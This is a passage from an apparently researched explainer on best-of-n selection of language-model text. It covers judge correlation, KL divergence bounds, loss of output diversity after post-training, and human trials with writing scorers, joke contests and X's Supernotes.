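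The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 over all the answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores, because some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones. A judge that recognises easy prompts therefore has a higher overall correlation, but this doesn't help it choose among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5's choices obtained 21% of the gain from perfect selection. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

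Pairwise accuracy avoids this problem if both texts in each pair answer the same prompt, but easy pairs can inflate it. The data also included a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including these answers in the comparisons raised GPT-5's accuracy from 67.6% to 88.2%, although the judge was no better at ranking the serious answers. Many benchmarks of writing also contain easy pairs, such as a published author's passage and an AI imitation. Even WQRM's 72.6% accuracy on the LAMP test set, which would mean a *c* of about 0.65, comes from comparing AI drafts with edited versions. WQRM may be less accurate on 16 unedited drafts from one generator.

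Landesberg also tested five judges on 500 of the prompts, and these results can be used to check the claim that *c* is the share of a perfect scorer's gain that a judge achieves.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Share of perfect gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
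| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

The last two columns are close for every judge, while the overall correlation always gives too high an estimate. The reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so the table is better evidence for the formula than for any judge's agreement with readers.

The formula predicted poorly in the test that most resembles ordinary best-of-n selection. One generator wrote four answers to each of 24 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini chose among them. The within-prompt correlation was 0.29, but the choices achieved only 2% of the gain from perfect selection. With so few prompts, chance could account for much of the shortfall.

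Tied scores are another possible cause. In the main test, GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, and two answers to the same prompt tied 67% of the time. Its accuracy was 67.6% with ties left out and 55.2% with each tie counted as half right. The conversion formula gives a *c* of 0.53 for the first accuracy and 0.16 for the second, while the measured value was 0.27. Measuring the correlation directly is therefore safer for a judge that gives round numbers.

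Averaging five ratings of each answer reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but the accuracy of the judge's choices rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly had mixed results. With two answers per prompt, it raised the share of a perfect judge's gain that the judge achieved from 21% to 61%, though some of those pairs were easy. With four answers and every pair compared, that share fell from 80% to 69% for GPT-5 and from 26% to 12% for GPT-4.1-mini. The four-answer tests used only 40 and 100 prompts. Rescaling the ratings can't help, because it leaves their order unchanged.

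The building manager could measure *c* by having the generator write several notices for each of 20 or 30 occasions and asking residents to rate them all. Subtracting each occasion's average from both the scores and the ratings removes the differences between occasions. The correlation between the adjusted scores and the adjusted ratings is *c*, and the standard deviation of the adjusted ratings is roughly *s*.

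### How far selection moves the text

Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how much selection changes a generator's output. To calculate it, they divide each text's probability after selection by its probability before, take the logarithm, and average over the selected texts. Zero means no change. A small value is usually good because it suggests that selection has preserved most of the generator's other abilities, which the scorer may not measure.

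For best-of-n, this takes only a few steps to work out. Let *u* be the share of the generator's possible drafts that score lower than a given draft. For that draft to be chosen, the other n − 1 must all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n × uⁿ⁻¹. With 16 drafts, the highest-scoring text becomes 16 times as likely as before, while a text in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this multiplier over the chosen drafts gives:

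KL divergence = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between best-of-*n* output and the generator's ordinary output is at most log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 1.84 nats for *n* = 16 and 3.62 for *n* = 100. Selection can't make any text more than *n* times as likely as it was. If the generator writes a certain kind of opening once in 10,000 drafts, best-of-16 will rarely produce one, however much readers would like it.

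Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that the generator never writes the same text twice. For the generator that can write only two texts, the true KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, because selection can at most return the better text every time. The formula gives 1.84 at *n* = 16 and keeps growing with *n*. With a real model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was also clearly too high once *n* reached about 20.

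In texts longer than a sentence or two, exact repeats are usually rare, so the formula is close to the true KL divergence. But it counts every difference in wording as a different text. Choosing among sixteen paraphrases of one water notice would give a KL divergence of about 1.84, even though residents might not care which one they received. A high KL divergence therefore doesn't show that selection has made a useful difference.

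Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) proved in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that best-of-n gives essentially the highest win rate possible for a given KL divergence. With continuous scores, best-of-4 wins 80% of comparisons, and the best possible reweighting of the generator's texts with the same KL divergence would win 80.4%. At *n* = 16 the difference is about 0.01 percentage points.

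That result concerns wins according to the scorer, so it doesn't mean that best-of-n is the best way to please readers. It also depends on counting narrow and clear wins equally. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares methods that only sample drafts and score them. Best-of-n is optimal for win rate, up to a logarithmic factor, but more sophisticated algorithms achieve a higher average reward.

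The KL divergence also limits the gain in average score, which can grow no faster than the square root of the divergence, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). For normally distributed scores, the limit at *n* = 16 is 1.92 standard deviations, and choosing the best of 16 drafts raises the average by 1.77.

### Why the spread matters twice

The spread *s* affects the gain both directly and through *c*. Suppose each score is the draft's quality plus an error of typical size *e*. Then c = s / √(s² + e²), so similar drafts are harder to rank. If *s* equals *e*, the correlation is 0.71. If the drafts become half as varied and the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls to 0.45. The gain falls by more than two thirds, because both *s* and *c* are smaller.

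In Landesberg's data, 19% of the variance in quality was between answers to the same prompt, so the standard deviation within a prompt was about 44% of the standard deviation over all answers. The answers came from several models and settings, so repeated drafts from one generator would probably vary less.

Most other research measures whether drafts have similar meanings, which is only indirect evidence about *s*. Five different metaphors could be equally good, so that choosing among them would gain nothing. Similar drafts could also differ greatly in value, for example if one of two almost identical notices gives the wrong day. Still, a model that keeps producing the same idea has fewer chances to produce a better one.

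### How similar are the drafts?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists to score similarity. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones about 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, one model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Alibaba models produced the same motto, word for word, for a page about success and wealth.

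A later analysis suggests that the problem is smaller than these numbers imply. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) had a language model label the main idea in each response, then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was about 0.70, and 20% of them were above 0.8. A metaphor about a river and one about a thief can score that high because both are short metaphors about time. But pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, so some of the repetition is real.

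Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Nobody has measured how often people would give the same answer, but the comparison is very old, so the models may partly be reflecting human habits.

Individual words show the same pattern. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six open models from three families on a task that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, each model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three families.

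### Why trained assistants repeat themselves

Much of the repetition comes from post-training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, 2026) tracked it across published intermediate versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt and estimated how many were effectively different in meaning. For story prompts, the number fell from 6.9 in the base model, the version before post-training, to about 2.6 in the finished assistants. Meanwhile, the wording became more varied, so the assistants told similar stories in different words.

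An LLM judge also preferred those assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so returning to the base model for its variety is a bad idea. If story quality were normally distributed with the same spread in both models, a 97% win rate would put the assistant's average story about 2.7 standard deviations ahead. Even a perfect scorer would then need to choose from roughly 150 base-model stories to match that average.

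One explanation for the loss is that people's ratings favour typical text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned its wording a higher probability. If a learned score contains this preference, reinforcement learning on that score raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one. With a power of two, a text that was twice as likely as an equally good alternative becomes four times as likely. This has the same effect as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5, but the change is built into the model.

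Ratings can't fully explain the loss of diversity, because much of it happens before training uses them. The version of Olmo designed to reason before answering lost 62% of its diversity, averaged over 15 tasks, when it was trained to imitate the output of two other models. Another version, trained on a wider range of sources, lost 38% at that stage and a further 23% when it was trained on preferred and rejected answers. A few thousand examples can be enough to create a habit. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

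The format of a conversation may also contribute. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the hidden markers separating a user's message from the model's reply make the replies more alike.

### Getting drafts that differ more

More variety among the drafts isn't always worthwhile, because it may lower their average quality. At *n* = 16 and *c* = 0.5, each extra point of spread adds 0.88 points to the chosen draft. Widening the spread from 1.0 to 1.3 points is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the average by less than about 0.26 points. This limit is somewhat higher if the wider spread also makes the drafts easier to rank. With only four drafts and the same *c*, the limit is about 0.15 points.

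Temperature is the simplest setting to change, but raising it restores little of the diversity that post-training removes. Yun and colleagues found that responses to open-ended prompts remained similar at high temperatures. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 and used min-p sampling, which excludes very improbable tokens to keep the text coherent. Even then, 61% of response pairs had a similarity above 0.8. This result is weak evidence against other sampling methods, because Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity.

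**Varied prompts** seem to do more. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their request for a metaphor, and all five made the responses more varied. The most effective told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. With that prompt, the effective number of directions in which one model's responses varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9, and the share of classifiable responses that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the researchers didn't test the quality of the metaphors.

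They also used one prompt wording at a time. For best-of-n, dividing the drafts among several wordings probably makes more sense, because a bad wording then spoils only a few drafts. The building manager could ask for four short notices, four friendly ones, four formal ones and four that begin with what residents should do.

**Asking for several drafts in one reply** can reduce repetition, because the model generates each draft with the earlier ones in its context. Zhang and colleagues' version, Verbalized Sampling, uses a prompt that requests five responses and an estimated probability for each. The user can also request only unlikely responses, such as those with a probability below 0.10. In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time, and it recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. Larger models benefited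 more. Quality fell when too many drafts were requested at once, so 16 drafts would need several requests.

The probabilities in Verbalized Sampling may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the method does about as well as asking for many answers at once, or slightly worse. On a set of simple questions, 100 answers from GPT-4o covered 93% of the possibilities with the plain request and 87% with Verbalized Sampling. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. The questions had short answers, so the comparison may differ for whole paragraphs.

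**Varied source material** changes the drafts' content as well as their wording. In WebGPT, each candidate answer came from its own web search, so the sources varied automatically. A manager could give the model only the plumber's message for some drafts, and last year's notice or a list of residents' past complaints for others. Drafts with different facts are likely to differ more in value to the reader, but the scorer then has to judge which facts matter, and many writing scorers have had little training in that.

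**Using several generators** adds variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues pooled the responses of all 15 models, the effective number of directions rose from 17.4 to 43.7, and to 120.2 with the poet prompt. Part of that increase is due to the pool's size, since it had 750 responses and each model had only 50. Adding a weaker generator can easily make the chosen draft worse on average. If the weaker generator's average draft is one standard deviation worse and *c* is 0.5, having it write 8 of the 16 drafts lowers the average by 0.5 *s* and adds only about 0.1 *s* to the gain from selection. A second generator is most useful when it is about as good overall but does better on different tasks.

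People who can modify the generator can also train or adjust it to produce more varied drafts. *CreativityNeuro* adjusts an open model's parameters, which reduced the share of its ten most frequent words by about 10 percentage points. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model to give a different kind of answer for each of several special tokens, and *PRISM* (2026) also trains models to produce more varied samples. The reasoning in *PRISM* applies directly to best-of-n, since rare but better outputs are harder to find when a model keeps returning to familiar ones.

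All these methods can also increase the scorer's errors. If some prompts specify long drafts and the scorer gives longer drafts higher scores, the longest drafts will tend to be chosen whatever their quality. Scores will vary widely, but *c* will be low. Variation helps most in qualities that the scorer measures accurately, so the manager should measure *c* again after changing how the generator produces drafts.

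## Do readers and expert writers prefer the selected text?

In the few trials that showed people selected text, readers usually preferred it, but by a modest margin. Professional writers showed the strongest preference, ranking the selected version of a paragraph above the alternatives about 70% of the time. Crowd-workers reading short stories showed a much weaker preference. In a 2026 joke-writing contest, a system that chose from 50 candidates did not measurably beat a simply prompted model.

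When readers compare the selected draft with a random draft from the same pool, any preference is due to the scorer, because both drafts come from the same generator and prompt. Comparing it with anything else, such as an unedited text or text from another company's model, mixes the scorer's contribution with those of the generator and the prompt. For example, residents might prefer draft 3 of the water notice to last year's notice, but the manager still wouldn't know whether scoring four drafts was worth the trouble. Few trials include a random draft. WebGPT's did, and the selected text had a win rate of 68%. A trial of fact-checking notes, which the next section covers, also included one.

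### Edited paragraphs

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested WQRM, their scorer for paragraphs, on edited versions of a text instead of fresh drafts. They started with 100 first drafts, half by GPT-4o and half by Llama 3.1 70B, written to 90 instructions for literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. For fiction and non-fiction, they derived instructions that could have produced existing published paragraphs and news articles. The marketing instructions asked for copy about products recommended by Wirecutter, a review site.

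A language model then edited each draft in three steps:

1. It listed phrases that weakened the writing, such as clichés.
2. It wrote a replacement for each phrase.
3. It substituted the replacements into the draft.

The researchers had trained this editing model on the professional edits in LAMP, the collection that also supplied WQRM's training data. They ran it 20 times on each draft, scored the results with WQRM and discarded any edit that scored below the first draft. They then took the highest-scoring edit and another at random from those that remained.

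Nine professional writers ranked the three versions of each text. They were recruited through the mailing lists of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. Three of them ranked each set, giving 300 rankings in all.

| Version | How the researchers obtained it | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Best edit | Highest WQRM score among the edits | 1.58 |
| Random edit | Random choice among edits that passed the filter | 2.09 |
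| First draft | Unedited output of the generator | 2.26 |

The 0.51-rank difference between the best edit and the random edit measures the scorer's contribution and accounts for three quarters of the total improvement over the first draft. Editing accounts for at most the other quarter, because the scorer had already removed the edits it rated lowest. With 100 sets of texts, the 0.51 difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.17 difference between the random edit and the first draft could be.

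Mean ranks can also be converted into win rates. A text's rank is one plus the number of texts placed above it, so the best edit's mean rank of 1.58 means that it lost an average of 0.58 of its two comparisons, a win rate of about 71%. This figure is slightly uncertain because the three mean ranks add up to 5.93 instead of 6, which suggests that some texts shared a rank.

If the best edit did about equally well against both alternatives, the previous section's formula gives a within-task correlation of about 0.4. WQRM's accuracy on the LAMP test set implied a correlation of 0.65, which would have produced a win rate of about 82%. Twenty edits of one paragraph are probably harder for WQRM to rank because they resemble one another more than the AI drafts and expert edits in that test set do. The 0.4 figure is also a slight underestimate, because the filter raised the quality of the random edits.

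### What the 66% and 72.2% figures measure

The trial is often summarised by two other numbers, 66% and 72.2%. According to the abstract, experts preferred the selected text in 66% of cases, and in 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. In their introduction, Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the same numbers as how often the experts' preferences matched WQRM's ranking. The second description fits the analysis better, because the analysis covers every pair of texts in a set, including the random edit compared with the first draft.

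The researchers filtered out cases where WQRM scored the first draft above either edit. The 66% is therefore roughly the average of three win rates: the best edit over the random edit, the best edit over the first draft, and the random edit over the first draft. If the best edit won 71% of its comparisons, the random edit must have beaten the first draft about 56% of the time.

Writers also agreed with WQRM more often when its scores for the two texts were further apart. When the scores differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed with WQRM 55% of the time, barely better than chance. When they differed by more than 3 points, agreement rose to 80%. WQRM agreed more closely with the majority of three writers than with individuals.

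A user could therefore treat a small lead as a tie and choose on other grounds, such as which version needs less checking. But the largest gaps in the trial probably came from comparing best edits with first drafts, so the 80% figure is weaker evidence about how well WQRM ranks several edits of the same text.

One set of texts from the trial illustrates a large gap in scores. In all three versions, a narrator gives their first novel to their father, who predicts they will be a great writer. The first draft, which scored 3.30, has "an embrace that spoke volumes" and ends by comparing the father's belief to a compass. The random edit scored 4.43 and kept that comparison. The best edit scored 6.84 and ends, "I swear I can still hear him now." It is about a third shorter than the first draft and cuts much of the commentary on what each moment meant. The writers ranked the three in the same order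 as WQRM. The best edit still has a flaw: the narrator keeps the father's old suitcase, "shuffling through it fondly".

The best edit had the best mean rank for both generators and all three kinds of writing, but its lead was larger for fiction than for non-fiction, and larger for GPT-4o's drafts than for Llama's. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that this is because WQRM's training data were mostly fiction and included no text by Llama. The lead in marketing copy is encouraging because marketing copy is so different from that training data.

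The judges, like the LAMP editors whose edits trained WQRM, came from creative writing programmes, where teachers commonly discourage clichés and over-explanation. The trial is therefore good evidence that WQRM can predict such writers' taste on new text, but weaker evidence about customers reading a product description, who may care more about the product's features.

### Short stories

Fein and colleagues trained a scorer on Reddit votes and tested it on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. The models wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowd-workers compared the highest-scoring story with the lowest-scoring one. The 46 workers, from the United States and Britain, chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41% of the time.

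This preference is small, given that the lowest-scoring of 64 stories should be much easier to beat than a typical one. Under the normal model from the previous section, these figures imply that the top story would beat a random story only about 54% of the time, and that the within-task correlation between the score and one crowd-worker's choice would be about 0.06.

The same scorer had matched Reddit votes 78% of the time, but those votes were on stories written by people, and the voters had chosen to read them. Both the authors and the audience were different in this trial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had matched 73% of the Reddit votes but did no better than chance here. Careless choices by individual crowd-workers probably explain some of the drop, so the score's correlation with the average reader's opinion may be higher than 0.06.

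Xia and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B write 16 stories for each of about 100 premises, at a temperature of 1. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Several scorers then each chose one story per premise. The researchers compared the scorers in pairs. The scorer whose choice the annotators had ranked higher won, and the two tied if they chose the same story. The two versions of StoryReward, the researchers' own scorer, chose the worse story in fewer than 30% of cases.

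This trial is the closest of these to ordinary best-of-*n* selection because it used one generator, fresh drafts and a realistic *n*. StoryReward selected better than its rivals, but Xia and colleagues do not report how much better its choices were than a random story. Beating another scorer may even be easier than beating a random choice. On their benchmark, QRM, a general-purpose scorer, found the best of four stories only 14.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

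The human rankings would make the missing comparison easy. A random choice from the 16 stories would rank 8.5 on average, and a perfect scorer's choice would always rank first. If StoryReward's choices ranked fifth on average, they would beat an average of 11 of the other 15 stories, a win rate of 73%.

In a further test by Xia and colleagues, a smaller Llama model wrote 16 stories for each prompt in another benchmark, and a language model rated the stories that each scorer chose. The stories chosen by StoryReward's two versions averaged 2.72 and 2.51, compared with 2.24 to 2.36 for the other scorers. Again the test included no randomly chosen story for comparison, and this time it had no human readers.

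StoryReward also appears to partly reward a surface feature. Xia and colleagues found that very short or very long sentences occurred 11.8% more often in the stories that its Qwen-based version chose from their benchmark than in the benchmark's winners, and 12.8% more often when it chose wrongly. They suggest that the scorer learned to treat uneven sentence lengths as a mark of quality because its training data included many stories by people. They also say that it remains difficult to find the best of several similar, good stories by language models, which is what best-of-n selection requires.

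### Jokes

A 2026 humour contest provides a test with more recent generators. It was part of SemEval, an annual series of contests in which research teams work on the same language task. *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, in which systems wrote short jokes in English, Spanish and Chinese. Each joke had to use a pair of uncommon words or respond to a news headline, which made it harder to repeat an old one. According to the MWAHAHA Competition's *Results* page, anyone on the internet could vote on pairs of jokes, and the organisers also paid people to vote. A statistical model turned the votes into ratings like those used in chess.

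*lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Tikhonov and Ivanov, 2026) describes an entry centred on selecting from many candidate jokes. Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 listed associations with the given words or headline, developed them and combined them into 50 candidates. Tikhonov and Ivanov used several models partly to avoid repeats, because an earlier study they cite found that more than 90% of 1,008 ChatGPT jokes repeated the same 25. They then removed near-duplicates and jokes that broke the rules.

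Their scorer compares jokes feature by feature. The researchers used a language model to describe how the two jokes in each training pair differed, then grouped thousands of these descriptions into 17 features, such as wordplay, exaggeration and a clear punchline. For a new pair, a language model picks the joke that shows more of each feature. A small statistical model, trained on people's choices, weights these picks to predict the winner. The system combines many of these predictions into a ranking and submits the top joke.

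The entry ranked first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish, but the MWAHAHA Competition explains that systems share a rank when the votes don't show a clear difference between them. The organisers' baseline, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first in every part of the contest. Castro and colleagues report that most of the elaborate systems rated above it were only marginally higher, with overlapping margins of error. Those margins were fairly wide. The one for Tikhonov and Ivanov's English jokes spanned 55 points, and on the usual chess rating scale a 55-point lead means winning about 58% of the time.

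This comparison doesn't isolate the scorer's effect, because Gemini's jokes came from a different model and prompt than the team's. To measure that effect, the team would also have had to enter random jokes from its own pool. The result still gives some reason to doubt that selection helped much. The scorer predicted 77% of people's choices on pairs from the team's own voting site, but only 61% on two other collections of jokes. The lower figure is probably the better guide to its accuracy in the contest, because the contest's voters were yet another audience and the rules prevented the team from using votes from the trial phase to adjust the scorer.

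If the scorer was right about 61% of the pairs in its pool, the chosen joke should have beaten a random candidate about 70% of the time. Gemini's jokes would have needed about the same win rate against the team's candidates to be roughly as good as the chosen ones. Selection probably gained less than the formula predicts, since the candidates came from strong models and would be hard to beat that often. But Gemini's jokes could have won that often if the team's multi-step prompts produced worse jokes than a plain request.

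Tikhonov and Ivanov's results also show how much humour varies between audiences. A version of their scorer trained on Reddit votes predicted 83% of choices on Reddit but only 51% to 52% elsewhere, where chance is 50%. They also asked a language model which joke was better, and its answers matched people's choices only 32% to 41% of the time. If the model were really that far below chance, reversing its answers would predict people's choices better than chance, so the calculation may have counted undecided answers as errors.

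*BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell, 2026) describes another entry, which generated up to 50 candidates in 15 comic styles and placed second in Chinese. A small model trained on the generator's own ratings ranked the jokes, and a person then helped choose among them, so the result reflects human judgement as well as the scorer. This is probably a sensible arrangement for someone who needs one good joke, because reading the top five takes less than a minute.

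### Small panels and short texts

All nine writers came from similar programmes, which is a larger problem than the small sample. If the rate at which individual writers preferred the best edit had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average of nine writers would have a standard error of about 3 points, small enough to distinguish 70% from 50%. Recruiting 90 more writers in the same way would reduce this error but wouldn't show what other readers prefer.

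The number of prompts matters as well. Extra readers reduce the noise in judging each story, but Fein and colleagues' results still depend on only 40 prompts. If the scorer did badly on five of them by chance, more crowd-workers would only measure those failures more precisely. A trial with a fixed budget would usually gain more from extra prompts than from extra readers per prompt, provided that several different people take part.

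The texts were also short, with paragraphs of a few hundred words at most in Chakrabarty and colleagues' trial and far shorter jokes. Choosing among whole drafts should work less well for long documents, because good and bad passages tend to average out. Suppose a report has nine equally important sections whose quality varies independently, each with standard deviation *s*. The standard deviation of the report's average quality is then only *s*/3. Choosing the best of 16 complete reports would therefore gain at most a third as much as choosing the best of 16 versions of each section, although both require generating 144 sections.

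In real documents, the quality of one section is not independent of the others. A weak plot can spoil every chapter of a story, for example, and choosing among whole drafts can still avoid that plot. Choosing section by section can also produce a document that repeats itself or changes tone. A reasonable compromise might be to choose among outlines first and then among versions of each section, with each new section written to follow the ones already chosen.

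### Better drafts or fewer bad ones?

The trials don't clearly show whether selection usually gets close to the best draft in the pool or only avoids the poor ones. If a scorer could identify the worst 40% of drafts but couldn't distinguish among the rest, it would choose at random from the remaining 60%, and its choice would beat a random draft 70% of the time. That is about the win rate of the best edits in Chakrabarty and colleagues' trial.

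The trial is therefore consistent with WQRM only avoiding bad drafts, but doesn't prove it. Writers' inconsistency pulls every win rate towards 50%, so WQRM may choose better than its 70% win rate suggests. The calibration result also suggests that it may, since agreement kept rising as the score gap grew.

Generating more than a few drafts adds almost nothing if the scorer can only recognise poor ones, because a handful of drafts will nearly always include an acceptable one. With four drafts, the chance that all of them fall in the worst 40% is below 3%. If the scorer can find the very best draft, the selected text keeps improving slowly as *n* grows.

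Xia and colleagues' rankings could show whether StoryReward can pick out the best stories or only avoids poor ones. Its choices should cluster in the first few of the 16 positions if it can pick out the best, and be spread fairly evenly over the top half or so if it only avoids poor ones.

Readers in these trials didn't compare the selected text with good human writing, so the trials don't show how good even the best draft in a pool is. The nearest evidence is a set of scores from the version of WQRM that Chakrabarty and colleagues retrained with award-winning authors' paragraphs. This version may overrate human writing. When several language models wrote from prompts of about 30 words, their median scores ranged from 4.8 to 6.6, compared with 8.9 for award-winning authors. With detailed prompts of 150 to 200 words, the newest models reached about 7.0, while creative writing students working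 from the same details reached 8.6. Scores rose with more detailed prompts, which suggests that a user can improve every draft in the pool by supplying better material. Selection alone cannot do this.

Except for the jokes, all the texts in these trials came from models released in 2024 or early 2025. Newer models probably write fewer plainly bad drafts, so a scorer would have fewer to filter out. If the remaining differences between drafts are mainly matters of taste, the gain from selection will depend more on whether the scorer was trained on judgments from readers like the intended ones. A trial with a current model could measure this gain simply by also showing the same readers a random draft from the same pool.

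## Can selection find text that people who disagree will both accept?

A scorer can select for text that opposing sides will both accept by predicting each person's reaction separately and then combining the predictions. This has made a modest difference in trials so far, with people favouring the selected text over an unselected draft about 60% of the time. The trials tested fact-checking notes on the social network X and statements of a group's shared position on political questions.

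Suppose three residents of a building share a garden. Two own dogs, and the third is afraid of dogs. The generator drafts two notices, and a scorer predicts, on a scale from 1 to 7, how much each resident would agree with each notice.

| Notice | Owner 1 | Owner 2 | Third resident | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs are welcome in the garden at any time. | 7 | 7 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Dogs may use the garden on a lead before 9 am. | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.7 |

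A scorer that predicts the average reaction would choose the first notice, even though one resident would strongly object to it. Choosing the second requires a different rule for combining the three predictions, and researchers have tried several.

### How Supernotes works

Community Notes is X's fact-checking programme. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful, and most notes never get that far. De, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Supernotes*, report that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never had one displayed. They built a system that combines the proposed notes on a post into a new one:

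1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, writes 100 candidate notes. The prompts contain different subsets of the volunteers' notes in different orders, so the candidates vary in content as well as wording.
2. Fixed rules remove candidates that have broken links, links that no volunteer supplied, or more than 280 characters of text. GPT-4o-mini then checks the rest for opinion, speculation and biased language.
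3. For each candidate, the system draws a random jury from the people who have rated notes on X. A neural network estimates how likely each juror is to give each of the three ratings.
4. The system draws one rating per juror at random, using those probabilities.
5. It combines the jury's ratings into a score and keeps the candidate with the highest one.

One post said that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if re-elected. A volunteer replied that Biden had no authority to do this, citing a Supreme Court ruling on student loans. Another volunteer mentioned a plan to remove medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote included both points in neutral language.

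De and colleagues trained the network on 2.1 million ratings from Community Notes. It receives 512 numbers that represent the post, 512 that represent the note, and two that represent the rater. The first of the rater's numbers measures how readily they call notes helpful, and the second measures their viewpoint. The network therefore makes the same prediction about a given note for any two raters who share both numbers.

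The random draw in step 4 corrects a bias. Suppose each of 20 jurors has a 60% chance of answering "helpful". Taking each juror's most likely rating would produce 20 "helpful" ratings, while random draws would produce about 12. When De and colleagues compared predicted scores with real ones, the average error was 0.16 with the most likely ratings and 0.09 with random draws.

The draws also add random noise, so choosing the highest of 100 scores favours candidates whose jurors happened to draw high ratings. Giving each juror a probability-weighted average rating would probably work better. It would remove the same bias without adding noise, because the scoring step only adds ratings together with fixed weights.

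### Rewarding agreement across viewpoints

The scoring step uses matrix factorisation, the method that Community Notes applies to real ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its central formula, which in words is:

predicted rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm starts from a large table of the ratings each person gave to each note, and finds the numbers that reproduce those ratings most closely. The data doesn't include which party a rater supports, but people who like the same notes end up with similar viewpoint numbers. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that these numbers match politics closely, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above it.

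For a new candidate note, the system already has the raters' numbers and only needs to find the note's helpfulness and slant. This is like fitting a straight line to points on a graph, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis and rating on the vertical axis. The line's slope is the note's slant. Its height at viewpoint zero, minus the baseline, is the note's helpfulness, which is used as the score.

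In the garden example, the dog owners are at −1 and the third resident is at +1, and we ignore the baseline and generosity. The line for the first notice falls from 7 to 1, so its height in the middle is 4.0. The line for the second falls from 5 to 4, so its height is 4.5 and it wins. If another dog owner moved in and gave the first notice a 7, its average would rise to 5.5 but its height in the middle would still be 4.0, so a group on one side can't win just by being large.

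This rule gives the two sides equal weight but doesn't guarantee that both are satisfied. A notice that the owners rated 7 and the third resident rated 3 would score 5.0 and beat one that everybody rated 4.5.

### What readers thought of the Supernotes

In tests on past ratings, the network had an AUC of 0.85, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Like a high overall correlation, a high AUC is only weak evidence that the network ranks the candidates for a single post well.

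A more relevant test measured how often the simulated jury picked the best of the volunteers' notes on the same post, as judged by real ratings. It did so 70% of the time, compared with about 36% for guessing. But volunteers' notes probably differ from one another much more than 100 summaries by one model do.

De and colleagues then recruited 42 American adults, with equal numbers leaning left and right. Each compared the Supernote with the best existing note for 12 posts, drawn from a pool of 100, without knowing which was which. They found the Supernote more helpful 75.2% of the time.

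Selection is only one possible reason for this result. A Supernote could combine facts and sources from several notes, so a randomly chosen summary might also have won. The researchers also included only posts whose Supernote had a predicted score above both 0.4, the level at which Community Notes counts a note as helpful, and the best existing note's score. A working system could reasonably show no Supernote on the other posts, but the win rate over all posts would probably be lower.

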